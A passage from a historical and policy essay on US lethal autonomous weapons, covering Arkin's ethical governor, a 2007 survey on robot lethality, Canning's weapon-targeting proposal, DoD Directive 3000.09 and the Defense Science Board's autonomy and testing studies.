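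The result depends heavily on the importance of the targets, which the team rated from 1 to 5. The targets on this mission had a 2. With a 1, the rules would have forbidden any harm to civilians, and the governor would have rejected the bomb and tried the missile. The number of civilian deaths the governor accepts therefore depends on a judgment that someone enters in advance. The team described the importance of these targets as "relatively low" in one place and "moderate" in another, so even the scale's inventors did not use it very precisely.

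As published, the procedure also stops at the first acceptable weapon. It finds the least harmful place to drop the bomb but does not check whether the Hellfire would spare the taxi. A commander might well prefer the bomb for its much better odds, but that is a moral choice, which the procedure leaves implicit in the order of its search.

In another scenario, the governor blocks an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counts as protected cultural property. Both scenarios assume that the drone has correctly identified the enemy. Arkin's team called this a major assumption and expected future sensors to justify it. In 2003, though, Patriot's software had labeled a British jet as an anti-radiation missile. A governor that received the same label would not have blocked the shot. It could stop an unlawful attack when the machine's information is correct, but it offers much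 less protection when that information is wrong.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan designed a "responsibility advisor", a component that addresses the operator's responsibility before a mission. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* describes their design and discusses the consequences of letting operators override the governor. Another component simulated guilt using a value that rose after an attack caused more damage than expected, which led the drone to restrict its own weapons.

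### What people thought of lethal robots

*Lethality and Autonomous Systems* reports a 2007 online survey in which Moshkina and Arkin asked people about a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions about lethal force. They received 430 sufficiently complete responses. The table gives the share of each group that accepted using the soldier or robot, averaged over six roles such as reconnaissance, crowd control and direct combat. Some people belonged to more than one group.

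| Group | Respondents | Soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics researchers | 234 | 86% | 74% | 53% |
| Military experience | 127 | 87% | 79% | 55% |
| Policymaking experience | 69 | 92% | 82% | 62% |
| General public | 116 | 80% | 70% | 43% |
| All | 430 | 85% | 73% | 51% |

Respondents' acceptance of autonomous robots depended heavily on the role. While 85% accepted using one for reconnaissance, only 30% accepted using one for crowd control. When asked directly about killing, 56% rejected letting an autonomous robot take a human life in either open warfare or covert operations. The 51% in the table therefore does not show majority support for autonomous killing, because it includes roles that rarely involve killing.

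About two thirds of respondents wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers. 59% thought an autonomous robot should be able to refuse an unethical order, and 69% expected robots to make it easier to start wars. In a separate analysis of the robotics researchers, Moshkina and Arkin found that those raised in the United States were more willing than others to use both soldiers and robots.

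The sample was far from representative. Moshkina and Arkin recruited volunteers by advertising in robotics publications, online groups and a few magazines. They also wrote to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied. Of the 87 people who gave incomplete responses, 43% stopped where the questions about soldiers and lethal robots began. Moshkina and Arkin thought the likely reason was discomfort with the subject. If so, the survey lost some of the people most opposed to these weapons, and its acceptance figures are probably too high. They treated most of the results as descriptive and ran statistical tests only on the robotics researchers' responses.

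### Machines that target weapons

Canning's proposal avoided much of this moral reasoning. A conference program from ASDEvents lists him as a chief engineer at Dahlgren. In 2004, he and three colleagues presented a concept for armed autonomous systems. He later developed the idea that a machine could attack weapons on its own, but only a person could decide to target people.

In Canning's scheme, a robot that met a man with a rifle would first use warnings or nonlethal means to persuade him to put the rifle down. If he did, the robot could destroy the rifle without hurting him. If he kept it, the robot could still attack the rifle, and any injury to him would count as a side effect. Because the target would be the rifle, the robot would never have to decide whether the man was an enemy fighter.

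Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, objected that robots could not reliably recognize weapons either. He gave the example of a child pointing an ice cream cone at a robot on patrol. Lin and colleagues agreed that if Sharkey was right, the proposal only postponed the problem of telling fighters from civilians. They still thought the proposal added a layer of protection and deserved more study.

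Even with better recognition, carrying a rifle would not prove that a man was a fighter, because many civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan kept rifles at home. It is also hard to shoot a rifle out of someone's hands without hitting him. Calling his death a side effect may matter in law, which distinguishes intended from incidental harm, but it would not make the robot much safer.

Canning's proposal is far more convincing for equipment with nobody in or near it, such as an incoming missile or a remote radar. But weapons that attacked such targets already existed, including Phalanx and Harpy. Canning turned this existing practice into a general principle, so his influence is difficult to prove. The 2012 directive has exceptions for some attacks on equipment, but its drafters could have based them on Phalanx without having heard of Canning.

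### What the military did with the work

Arkin tested his governor only in simulation, and no US weapons program has publicly reported using one. But he did present his work to defense officials, and his final report lists 26 talks. In September 2007 he spoke at a workshop on autonomy held by the Office of the Secretary of Defense and at an Army robotics workshop in Detroit. In April 2009 he addressed an Army Science Board study on armed ground robots. The list does not show what officials did after hearing about the governor.

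The Cal Poly group released its report in February 2009 (Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released*, 2009). That year it also published a shorter version, *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009), which lists the US Naval Academy as one of Lin's affiliations. The ideas might have reached future officers through the Academy.

Official documents began to mention ethics at about the same time. In 2009 the Air Force published a long-range plan for drones, which stated that leaders would have to resolve legal and ethical questions before allowing machines to make lethal decisions. Despite the timing, that statement is much too general to credit to any of these studies, because lawyers and officers could easily have written it without them.

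In 2014 the Office of Naval Research awarded a group of universities led by Tufts about $7.5 million over five years to study moral competence in robots. The researchers wanted to know how people make moral judgments and whether a robot could reason in a similar way. A medical robot, for example, might have to decide whether to interrupt one task to help a wounded soldier. The grant is the clearest sign of the office's continued interest, since the office had also funded the 2008 report, which called for this kind of research.

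Even so, the report may not have led to the grant. In 2006, Selmer Bringsjord, a member of the 2014 team, wrote a paper on logical methods for robot ethics with Paul Bello, who later ran the Navy program that awarded the grant, so their interest in the subject predated the report by at least two years. DARPA later funded work on machine ethics too, but by then the field was much larger, and the ideas could have come from many places.

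Of the four tests, the Cal Poly report does well only on timing. It came early enough to affect later decisions, but no published decision cites it. Its most specific restrictions were not original, since Sharkey had already suggested kill boxes and Canning had suggested targeting weapons rather than people. The SWORDS malfunctions are also a good alternative explanation for any caution about armed ground robots after April 2008.

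Arkin's possible path to influence is better documented because of his talks. A governor in a weapon would closely match his work, but no publicly known weapon has one. His survey gave the Army evidence that most respondents opposed autonomous killing, yet no published requirement or rule refers to it. Canning was well placed to have influence because he worked inside a Navy laboratory, but Phalanx and similar weapons explain the same choices at least as well as his work does.

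The work may have had more influence on how people argued about autonomous weapons. Arkin gave officials and scholars a new claim to debate, that an autonomous weapon might obey the law better than a soldier. Carol Weiss called this kind of influence "enlightenment", and it worried Arkin's critics.

### Did ethics research make the weapons acceptable?

By 2007 Sharkey was warning that the military might use ethics research as an excuse. Defense organizations could point to the scholars they were paying and then proceed without dealing with the risks. This could happen even if the researchers acted in good faith. Researchers who ask how to make a lethal robot behave well already assume that such robots will exist, and words such as "conscience" and "guilt" can make a list of rules seem more trustworthy than it is.

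The researchers' own statements give the critics some support. Moshkina and Arkin wrote that one purpose of the survey was to "understand, define, and shape expectations" about battlefield robots. Lin and colleagues wanted to "head off a potential backlash" and closed by warning that "irrational public fears" could derail research. These aims are odd for a neutral investigation of risk and would have suited a sponsor who wanted to make armed robots more acceptable.

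It is much harder to show that the research had this effect. In *Governing Lethal Behavior*, Arkin and Briggs (2010) quote a 2007 request for proposals in which the Army expected armed unmanned systems to become "extremely common" and asked bidders to consider fully autonomous attacks. The Army issued this request before Arkin finished his governor, and Congress had set its goals for unmanned vehicles six years before his grant began. The demand for these weapons clearly did not depend on ethicists. The research could still have weakened opposition to them, but the survey suggests much opposition remained in 2007.

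Arkin based his reply on how soldiers behave. In a 2006 Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% admitted mistreating civilians unnecessarily, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical conduct. Arkin argued that a robot could do better because it would not act from fear or revenge and would not need to shoot first to protect itself. He presented this as a research hypothesis in his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He did not expect robots to be perfect, but he thought that if they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, refusing to study them would also lead to deaths.

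In a later chapter for the United Nations, Arkin added that a human would still be "in the loop" at the highest level, because a robot would act only in support of a mission that people had given it. This will not satisfy critics who want a person to judge each attack. But Arkin also came to support a moratorium on deployment until such weapons could meet international standards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was simply helping to justify the weapons.

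Arkin's comparison with soldiers is reasonable, but it was a prediction that the simulations could not test. They began with the enemy already identified, while many wrongful killings happen because soldiers do not know who the enemy is. A governor might well have prevented some deliberate crimes, but Sharkey's doubts were mostly about mistakes, and Arkin had much less to offer on those. In later work, Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Alan Wagner also applied the same concerns to robots that care for children and the elderly.

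Lin and colleagues answered Sharkey differently. They thought outsiders could easily tell whether the military was using ethicists as cover by looking at how much it spent on ethics research and whether it ignored the advice. The $7.5 million grant counts in the Navy's favor on spending, but there is almost no evidence of whether it ignored the advice, since it published no response to the report's recommendations. The group also conceded that by the time anyone noticed, it could be too late for the people harmed.

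## The 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09 on November 21, 2012. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, it was the first policy that any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The directive bound every service, command and agency in the Pentagon and could keep a program from entering development, whereas an ethics report could only advise a program office. If the earlier warnings about Patriot, battlefield ethics or testing had much influence on US weapons, that influence should be visible in the directive. But the directive cites none of them, and its eight references are all to other Pentagon policies.

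### Why the Pentagon wanted a policy

Much of the drafting history comes from Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked on drone policy as a civilian in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, he describes a department that was buying drones faster than it could think about them. It spent about $300 million a year on them in the 1990s, over $2 billion in 2005 and over $6 billion in 2011.

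The Pentagon also published a series of roadmaps for unmanned systems, each covering the next 25 years. The 2005 edition looked toward "fully autonomous swarms", and the 2011 edition described four levels of autonomy, from human operated to fully autonomous. The Pentagon's interest in autonomy was mostly practical. An enemy with modern equipment could jam a drone's radio link. Remote control also took a lot of people, since keeping one Predator or Reaper over an area around the clock required seven to ten pilots and about 20 sensor operators.

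In its 2009 plan for drones, the Air Force called for settling "in the near term" whether and in what circumstances machines should be able to make lethal decisions, who would be responsible for mistakes, and what limits should apply. Colleagues asked Scharre these questions, but he couldn't answer them. The Pentagon had no policy on autonomy, and by his account "there wasn't even a conversation under way". Defense Secretary Robert Gates wanted more drones in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Scharre spent most of his time getting the bureaucracy to supply them.

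Scharre then helped write the 2011 roadmap, whose temporary answer was that humans would keep control "for the foreseeable future" over the use of force by unmanned systems and the choice of individual targets. He calls this the first official Pentagon statement on lethal autonomy and admits that it contained little. An engineer could not tell from it how much control was enough, or whom to ask about an exception.

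Scharre led the working group that produced the directive, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Paul Scharre Bio* (2023) confirms. He also helped draft the 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review and the 2012 strategic guidance, so he was used to writing policy that many offices had to accept. It is hard to establish who else was in the group or when it first met, but it probably did most of its work between the 2011 roadmap and the autumn of 2012. The directive cites a document dated September 26, 2012, so somebody was still editing the text in the eight weeks before Carter signed it.

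The directive assigns duties to the Pentagon's officials for policy, acquisition, personnel, testing, law, information security and public affairs, and to the services and the Joint Chiefs. Pentagon offices normally review a directive that gives them work, so all of these probably had some say in the wording. Any of them could have introduced an idea from an earlier study without Scharre knowing its source.

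Scharre says the policy was meant mainly to reduce the chance that a weapon would attack something its operators did not intend, and to tell developers what they could build without special permission. He has a stake in how people judge the directive, but the Air Force's request is good independent evidence that at least one service wanted an answer.

### What the text required

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons would meet the standard, and the text does not settle the question. The standard also applied to the design of the weapon as a whole, so a commander could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch it, without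 approving each attack.

Three kinds of weapon needed only the Pentagon's ordinary approvals:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons**, with lethal or nonlethal force. If one was on an unmanned vehicle that lost its radio link, it could not go on to choose new targets.
- **Supervised autonomous weapons** that defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. They could not select humans as targets.
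- **Autonomous weapons that use nonlethal, non-kinetic force against equipment**, such as some kinds of radar jamming.

Any other use of autonomy in a weapon needed approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first before formal development and again before fielding. The directive did not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

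Before development, the three officials had to confirm that the design allowed appropriate human judgment and had safeguards against failure and hijacking. The weapon had to finish an engagement in the time its operators intended, or else stop or request instructions. Development also required a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the officials had to confirm that tests had assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, operators could understand its controls, training and doctrine were ready, and lawyers had completed their review.

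In cases of "urgent military operational need", the same three officials could ask the deputy secretary to waive all of these requirements except legal review. The directive did not define urgent need either. Human Rights Watch called the waiver a "loophole within this loophole" because a weapon could reach the field without some of the tests. On a literal reading, the deputy secretary could also waive the approvals, but only if the officials who normally gave them asked.

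The directive's testing rules required testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the weapon does in a complicated environment that it wasn't designed to do. Each change made after the weapon's first operational test required regression testing, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Testers also had to identify any new operating states and any changes to the "state transition matrix", a table of how the system can move from one state to another.

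Suppose a drone has four states: search, track, attack and return. Its table has 4 × 4 = 16 entries, counting the cases in which it stays in the same state. An update adds a fifth state, in which the drone waits for a better shot. The table now has 25 entries, nine of them new and in need of examination. One of the new entries shows whether the drone can go from waiting to attacking without checking its target again.

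The method is much harder to apply to realistic software. A system with only 20 on-off settings has about a million possible states and about a trillion possible transitions. The directive called for automated tools "whenever feasible", but no tool can try every combination against an enemy who is also changing tactics. Human Rights Watch thought it might be impossible to prove in advance that a fully autonomous weapon would protect civilians in all circumstances. The directive called for testing rather than such proof, to a standard that fit the consequences of a mistake, and left officials to set that standard.

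### A weapon that hunts radars

Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that carries explosives and has no link to its operator. The drone would circle for two hours over an area 50 kilometers across, listen for a particular model of enemy air-defense radar, and dive into the first one it detects.

This drone is probably not semi-autonomous, because the operator has chosen an area and a type of radar but not a particular radar. In his 2018 Carnegie Council talk, *Army of None*, Scharre made the same distinction between two existing weapons. A pilot who fires an American anti-radiation missile already knows of a radar to attack. The Israeli Harpy can search over hundreds of kilometers, so its user only needs to think there may be radars in the area.

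But the 2012 text allowed a semi-autonomous weapon to attack "specific target groups" without defining the term. The Air Force might have argued that all the radars of one enemy battalion were such a group. Robert Work, who had the power to grant waivers as deputy secretary from 2014 to 2017, might have been sympathetic. He told Scharre that he saw no problem with firing a missile into an area where a hostile battalion was operating and letting the missile select which vehicles to hit.

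If the argument failed, the other two exemptions would not help. The drone is not defending a manned base or vehicle, so the first does not apply. The other covers "non-lethal, non-kinetic" force against equipment, such as "some forms" of electronic attack. The drone attacks equipment, but its explosive is kinetic and may kill the radar's crew. The directive's glossary does count anti-radiation weapons as a form of electronic attack, but the exemption covers only some forms, and a weapon that blows up the radar is a poor fit.

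The drone therefore needs senior review. The reviewers would want to know how it behaves if the enemy sets up a decoy transmitter or parks the radar next to a hospital. They might well approve it. Frank Kendall, one of the three reviewers when he was under secretary for acquisition, told Scharre that he considered attacks on radars fairly straightforward and did not expect many people to object. If the Air Force replaced the explosive with a jammer, the drone could search the same area by itself without senior review.

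### A weapon that hunts people

Suppose the Army wants a small armed drone that recognizes and shoots people carrying rifles. In one version, an operator watches the video and picks each person to attack. That makes the drone semi-autonomous, so it needs only the ordinary approvals, even though its software may find people, suggest which to attack first and decide exactly when to fire. If the radio link fails, the drone may finish attacking the person the operator chose but may not look for somebody else.

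In another version, the drone guards a base and chooses which people to attack while an operator watches. This version needs senior review because the exemption for supervised defenses does not cover weapons that select humans as targets. Using rubber bullets would not exempt the Army from review, since the exemption for nonlethal weapons covers only non-kinetic attacks on equipment. An unsupervised version that roams goes through the same review as the radar hunter. The directive did not prohibit machines that choose human targets or set a higher standard for them.

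The three reviewers would have to be satisfied that troops could use the drone in accordance with the law of war, but not every objection to the drone is a legal one. In Afghanistan in 2004, a girl of five or six circled Scharre's sniper team with her goats while reporting its position to the Taliban by radio. He believes the law would have allowed the team to shoot her and that doing so would plainly have been wrong. His team never considered shooting her, but a drone that followed only the law might have fired.

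The directive listed the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, but no separate moral test. So a reviewer worried about the girl would have to argue that the drone left too little room for human judgment. The reviewer could at least use the vagueness that Human Rights Watch criticized to make that argument.

### Comparing the clauses with earlier warnings

Only the Air Force plan and the 2011 roadmap have a documented path to the directive, through Scharre. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also repeats the phrase "individual targets" from the roadmap, which kept the choice of those targets under human control. The Air Force plan barely qualifies as a cautionary study, because it promoted autonomy as well as identifying risks, and the service wrote it to plan its own future rather than to investigate dangers.

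The directive answered most of the Air Force's questions. It set out when weapons could use autonomy and within what limits. It required people who authorize, direct or operate a weapon to take "appropriate care" and obey the law. Like the Navy-funded ethics report, it did not settle who is to blame if they do so and the weapon still kills the wrong person.

Several of the directive's clauses are consistent with a response to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The directive required controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Confusion about Patriot's status contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown, if John Hawley's account is right. The directive also limited its exemption for supervised defenses to very fast or very large attacks, the cases in which the Defense Science Board's Patriot task force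 thought automatic operation made sense.

The directive matches Hawley's work most closely on training, which he had complained that testers could not make the Army improve. It required the services to certify that operators had been trained, and the three reviewers had to check before fielding that the training was adequate. But supervised defenses were exempt from this senior review, so a new Patriot would have avoided the check that best addressed Hawley's complaint. If the drafters had been following his work, they would probably not have allowed that exemption.

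No known evidence shows that the Patriot studies reached the directive's drafters. Scharre used Patriot as an example in his 2018 talk, but that does not show what the group had read in 2012. Almost any engineer who had worked on a cockpit or a power plant could have suggested a requirement for understandable controls. The Patriot accidents were also well known inside the Pentagon, and they would have given the drafters reason to write the same clauses even without a study.

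The directive partly resembled John Canning's proposal for machines that target weapons and not people, but its drafters did not adopt the most distinctive part of his idea. It barred supervised defenses from selecting humans as targets and limited the exemption for nonlethal weapons to attacks on equipment. Canning's robot that attacks a rifle in a man's hands would still have needed senior review because it used kinetic force.

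The exemption for jammers combined two limits that the Navy-funded ethics report had suggested, one on targets and one on lethal force. The combination is a more specific match than either limit alone. Work gave a simpler explanation in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?* (2019). He said the drafters were describing a weapon the Pentagon already had, the Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, which can fly on its own and jam radars.

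Work exaggerated when he called the decoy the only autonomous weapon the Pentagon had at the time, since Phalanx and Patriot's automatic mode also met the directive's definition. He may have been right about unsupervised weapons. In the 1980s the Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that searched for Soviet ships over the horizon, but it retired that version in the 1990s. Sailors had been unsure when they would ever fire an expensive missile at ships they had not yet found. The exemptions therefore match the weapons in service in 2012 better than they match any study.

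The Defense Science Board published a report on autonomy in the summer of 2012. The Federation of American Scientists discussed the directive alongside the board's call to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions" in a notice the week after Carter signed it. The two documents are compatible because an organization that wants more autonomy needs a way to trust it. The directive also told the under secretary for acquisition to oversee research into new methods of verification and validation, which suggests that the Defense Department thought existing methods were inadequate. Concern about testing was also a major theme of the board's work.

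The report came out a few months before Carter signed the directive, barely early enough to influence it, since the drafters had probably settled most of the structure by then. They could have seen earlier drafts of the report or heard briefings on it. The board's advice also passed through the under secretary for acquisition, who was one of the directive's three reviewers. The report could plausibly have influenced the directive in these ways, but these facts don't show that it did. Regression testing was already ordinary practice in software engineering, so its appearance in the directive needs no special explanation.

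The missing citations are weak evidence against influence, since Pentagon directives usually cite other policies rather than research, and an idea could have reached the group through a briefing or a conversation. But for Patriot, Canning and the ethics report, there is only a resemblance and no evidence of borrowing. In each case, the military had equipment or experience that could have suggested the same rule.

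### Human Rights Watch and the public debate

On November 19, 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Carter signed the directive two days later. The report could at most have hurried the signature, because no Pentagon working group could have drafted 15 pages and obtained the agreement of a dozen offices in two days.

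The documents also differ in content. *Losing Humanity* called for a permanent prohibition, while the directive created an approval procedure. They agreed mainly in treating automatic defenses such as Phalanx more leniently than other weapons. The two organizations could easily have reached this position separately because those defenses were old, familiar and aimed mostly at missiles.

Older public criticism is harder to rule out as an influence. Noel Sharkey had been warning about armed robots since at least 2007, and the Air Force conceded in 2009 that the ethical questions were serious. The directive assigned the Pentagon's public affairs chief to coordinate guidance on autonomous weapons, so its drafters expected questions about them. Public concern may have helped persuade senior officials that the subject deserved a formal policy.

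However, most of the organized pressure came too late to influence the 2012 directive. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013. In *What degree of human involvement should there be* (2021), an interview with Metis, a German military university's think tank, Scharre credited such groups and a 2013 United Nations report with putting the issue on the international agenda.

The military's own wish for clear rules best explains why the directive existed. It accounts for the timing, the roadmap and the exemptions for weapons already in use. It is a weaker explanation for the directive's long list of ways a weapon can fail, which includes coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and "human-machine interaction failures". Clearing up a bureaucratic question would not have required that list. Accidents and earlier warnings probably had some influence on the list, but it is too broad to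 trace to any one of them. Sharkey thought the list counted against the Pentagon, because developers could do little about most of the failures on it.

### Did the directive hold autonomous weapons back?

In April 2013 Human Rights Watch called the directive "in effect a moratorium". It read the text as banning lethal force by fully autonomous weapons for up to ten years, unless senior officials waived the ban. It welcomed this but wanted more, because the directive would expire in 2022 unless the Pentagon renewed it, did not apply to the CIA, and left open the possibility of selling the weapons abroad.

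Scharre describes the directive as a set of traffic lights. Weapons that used autonomy in familiar ways got a "green light", and new uses got a "yellow light", which meant senior review. The text supports him, since it required approval for lethal autonomous weapons and listed what a weapon had to do to get it, rather than forbidding them and allowing exceptions. Human Rights Watch also credited the directive with requiring a human "in the loop" for decisions to use lethal force, but the directive contained no such requirement.

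On paper, the directive was somewhat more permissive than the 2011 roadmap, which had kept lethal decisions under human control for the foreseeable future. But the roadmap was a planning document that nobody had to obey. Before November 2012, a service that wanted to develop a weapon like the radar hunter had no special procedure to follow. Afterward, it had to get the agreement of three of the most senior people in the Pentagon on two separate occasions. This was a real obstacle, and it came before the service could spend large sums and become attached to the program.

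The directive may have seemed a bigger obstacle than it was. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's office for defending against small drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorize each engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says "He is simply wrong". The misunderstanding was still common enough in 2025 that Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on the policy at the Pentagon, set out to correct it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

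Even people who understood the rule could have trouble following it. Scharre told Sydney Freedberg, for *DoD's Clarified AI Policy Flashes 'Green Light' for Robotic Weapons* (2023), that the 2012 version required a review but did not explain how to start one or whom to contact. A program manager with a schedule to keep might reasonably have left an operator in charge of each shot to avoid the review. If so, the directive, which was supposed to tell the services what they were allowed to do, restrained autonomous weapons partly because it was unclear.

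Some evidence suggests that the directive affected how the services presented their plans. On February 11, 2019, the Army asked companies for a system called ATLAS that would help ground vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster. By February 22, it had added a paragraph stating that the project followed the directive and did not change Pentagon policy. C4ISRNET reported the new paragraph but no change to the technology, which suggests the Army was offering reassurance more than limiting the system.

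It is also unclear how much the directive had to restrain. Kendall told Scharre that the Pentagon had not had a weapon "even remotely close to autonomously lethal", so the review had not yet been used. The directive may have discouraged proposals, but in 2012 target-recognition software was still poor and many officers did not want to give up control. Scharre said in 2019 that the directive created a process without settling the larger question of what role humans should have.

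The views of the officials in charge could also change quickly. Larry Schuette, then director of research at the Office of Naval Research, told Scharre that the military would be "violently opposed" to robotic hunter-killers until it decided that it needed them. He compared them to unrestricted submarine warfare, which by his account the Navy spent two decades promising never to wage. The Navy ordered it four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Under the directive's waiver for urgent need, officials could have made a similar reversal without rewriting the policy.

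## The Defense Science Board's autonomy studies and weapons testing

Ashton Carter, then under secretary for acquisition, asked the Defense Science Board for advice on autonomy more than two years before he signed the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The board delivered its report in July 2012 and finished a second study for the same office in 2016. In both, it urged the Pentagon to use more autonomy and found that testers lacked good ways to check the software. This was a serious problem because the directive required testers to look for surprising behavior.

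### The 2012 study

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reproduces the request for the study from Carter's office. The office wanted a roadmap for realizing the "battlefield potential of autonomous systems" as quickly as possible, and it listed "failures of imagination" among the likely barriers. It also asked about new vulnerabilities and special testing needs, so some warnings were part of the assignment.

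Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory led the task force. Three of its members worked for the weapons makers Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. The task force listed 24 briefings, six from contractors and none from the Pentagon's operational test office, which is a strange omission because its study went on to criticize testing.

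The task force concluded that the services were neglecting proven functions, such as automatic takeoff and landing and automatic return to base after losing a radio link. It partly blamed the word "autonomy", which made some military leaders imagine computers "taking uncontrolled action". The task force wrote that people supervise every autonomous system at some level. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) said that the board was not calling for "Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

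Weapons that choose their own targets were a small part of the study. The task force expected a person to stay "in the loop" for decisions to release weapons, even if one operator supervised several drones. But it told the Pentagon to consider autonomous ground robots that could fight an enemy's robots, and it is hard to see how a person could approve each shot in such a fight.

Most of the warnings concerned poor design and haste. The services had rushed unmanned systems to Iraq and Afghanistan, and troops often first learned to use them in combat. Many systems were "brittle": they worked well in expected situations and failed badly in others. The task force linked new kinds of failure to friendly-fire deaths, citing two works, one of them a paper on Patriot by John Hawley and a colleague. The board therefore knew of Hawley's research by 2012, though the directive's drafters may not have.

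The task force described operators' lack of trust as an obstacle, although it had given good reasons for that distrust. One of its remedies was training to "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems". But Patriot crews in 2003 had trusted their system too much. Training can make operators more confident without making a weapon more reliable, so the value of this advice depended on the quality of the testing.

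### The case against "levels of autonomy"

Pentagon planners often sorted unmanned systems by level of autonomy, and the 2011 roadmap used four levels. The task force wanted to abandon levels because a single one can't describe everything a system does. On the same mission, a drone may fly its route alone, request approval before changing course and leave every decision to fire to a person. The task force also thought that levels drew engineers' attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator worked together.

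It proposed that designers look at each system in three ways:

- They should decide which mental tasks go to the computer and which to people, from the operator up to the mission commander.
- They should work out how that division changes during a mission, for instance when there is less time to respond.
- They should state the trade-offs openly. Software tuned for familiar situations gives more precise results in them but copes worse with surprises.

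The task force warned that if designers made these choices without noticing, the results could include "avoidable collateral damage" and accidents that investigators would attribute to "human error". This warning fairly describes what happened with Patriot.

The directive categorized weapons by what the operator decides rather than by the roadmap's four levels. This was closer to the task force's approach, but the directive still put each weapon in just one category.

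### Tests that did not fit the software

As of 2012, no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before troops received it. The military had fielded prototypes first to meet wartime needs. This was probably the Defense Science Board's most serious warning, because it meant the normal safeguard had never worked as intended for this kind of equipment.

The normal testing process also suited autonomous systems badly. In a conventional test, engineers repeat an action, measure the result and compare it with a written specification. An autonomous system may reach its goal in several acceptable ways, so testers cannot specify one correct result in advance. The task force wanted testers to judge whether the system accomplished its mission and to predict what it might decide, with a stated degree of uncertainty. Its model was IBM's Watson, a computer that competed on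 the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and gave a confidence level for each answer.

Safety rules at test ranges also made autonomous systems harder to test. A range normally confines an unmanned system to an area based on its planned route. If the system strays, safety staff may stop the test or even destroy the system, so a drone could be shot down because it found a better route. Some ranges had relaxed these rules for long-range missiles by calculating the risk to people nearby. That calculation requires a good model of how the weapon will behave, and testers did not have one for autonomous systems.

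### How many trials would be enough?

Testers would face a problem of numbers even with perfect ranges. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target in a fraction *p* of its engagements. The chance of *n* independent trials without a single such mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need a run of successes so long that a weapon with that failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

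0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives roughly the number of trials testers need if the weapon never fails. The table also lists the number they need if it fails once.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
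| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Firing 29 missiles without a mistake shows only that mistakes probably happen less than 10% of the time. If each trial used up a $100,000 drone, 2,995 trials would cost about $300 million.

Patriot shows how quickly these numbers become impractical. In 2003 it shot down about 1 in 20,000 friendly flights. To be 95% confident that the rate was lower, testers would have had to expose Patriot to about 60,000 friendly flights without a shootdown, more than the 41,000 the coalition flew during the war.

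The calculation also holds only if the trials represent the conditions in which the weapon will fight. Three thousand trials in a clear desert at noon are weak evidence of how it will perform in a foggy city. Suppose testers consider five conditions (weather, terrain, jamming, the type of target and the number of civilians nearby), each with four variations. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and testing each one to the same standard would take about 3 million trials. Engineers can reduce this number if they have good reason to think that some combinations do not matter, but that is difficult to know with complicated software.

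A software update can make earlier test results obsolete. A program that updates its target recognition four times a year may need another 2,995 trials after each update, unless engineers can show that the update did not change the relevant behavior. A weapon that learns from experience can also change between updates.

The arithmetic is less meaningful when an enemy can exploit the software's mistakes. For example, software might mistake a bus for a missile launcher if the bus's roof has a certain pattern. If the pattern appeared in 1 of 5,000 random trials, testers would have a better than even chance of never seeing the mistake in 3,000 trials. But an enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on every bus in the city, and the failure rate could rise from 1 in 5,000 in testing to close to 100% in the war.

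Simulation makes thousands of trials affordable, but it tests the weapon only against what the programmers thought to include. Live trials are still needed to check whether the simulation is realistic, and a few dozen of them cannot show that it is realistic for every rare case.

### The 2016 study

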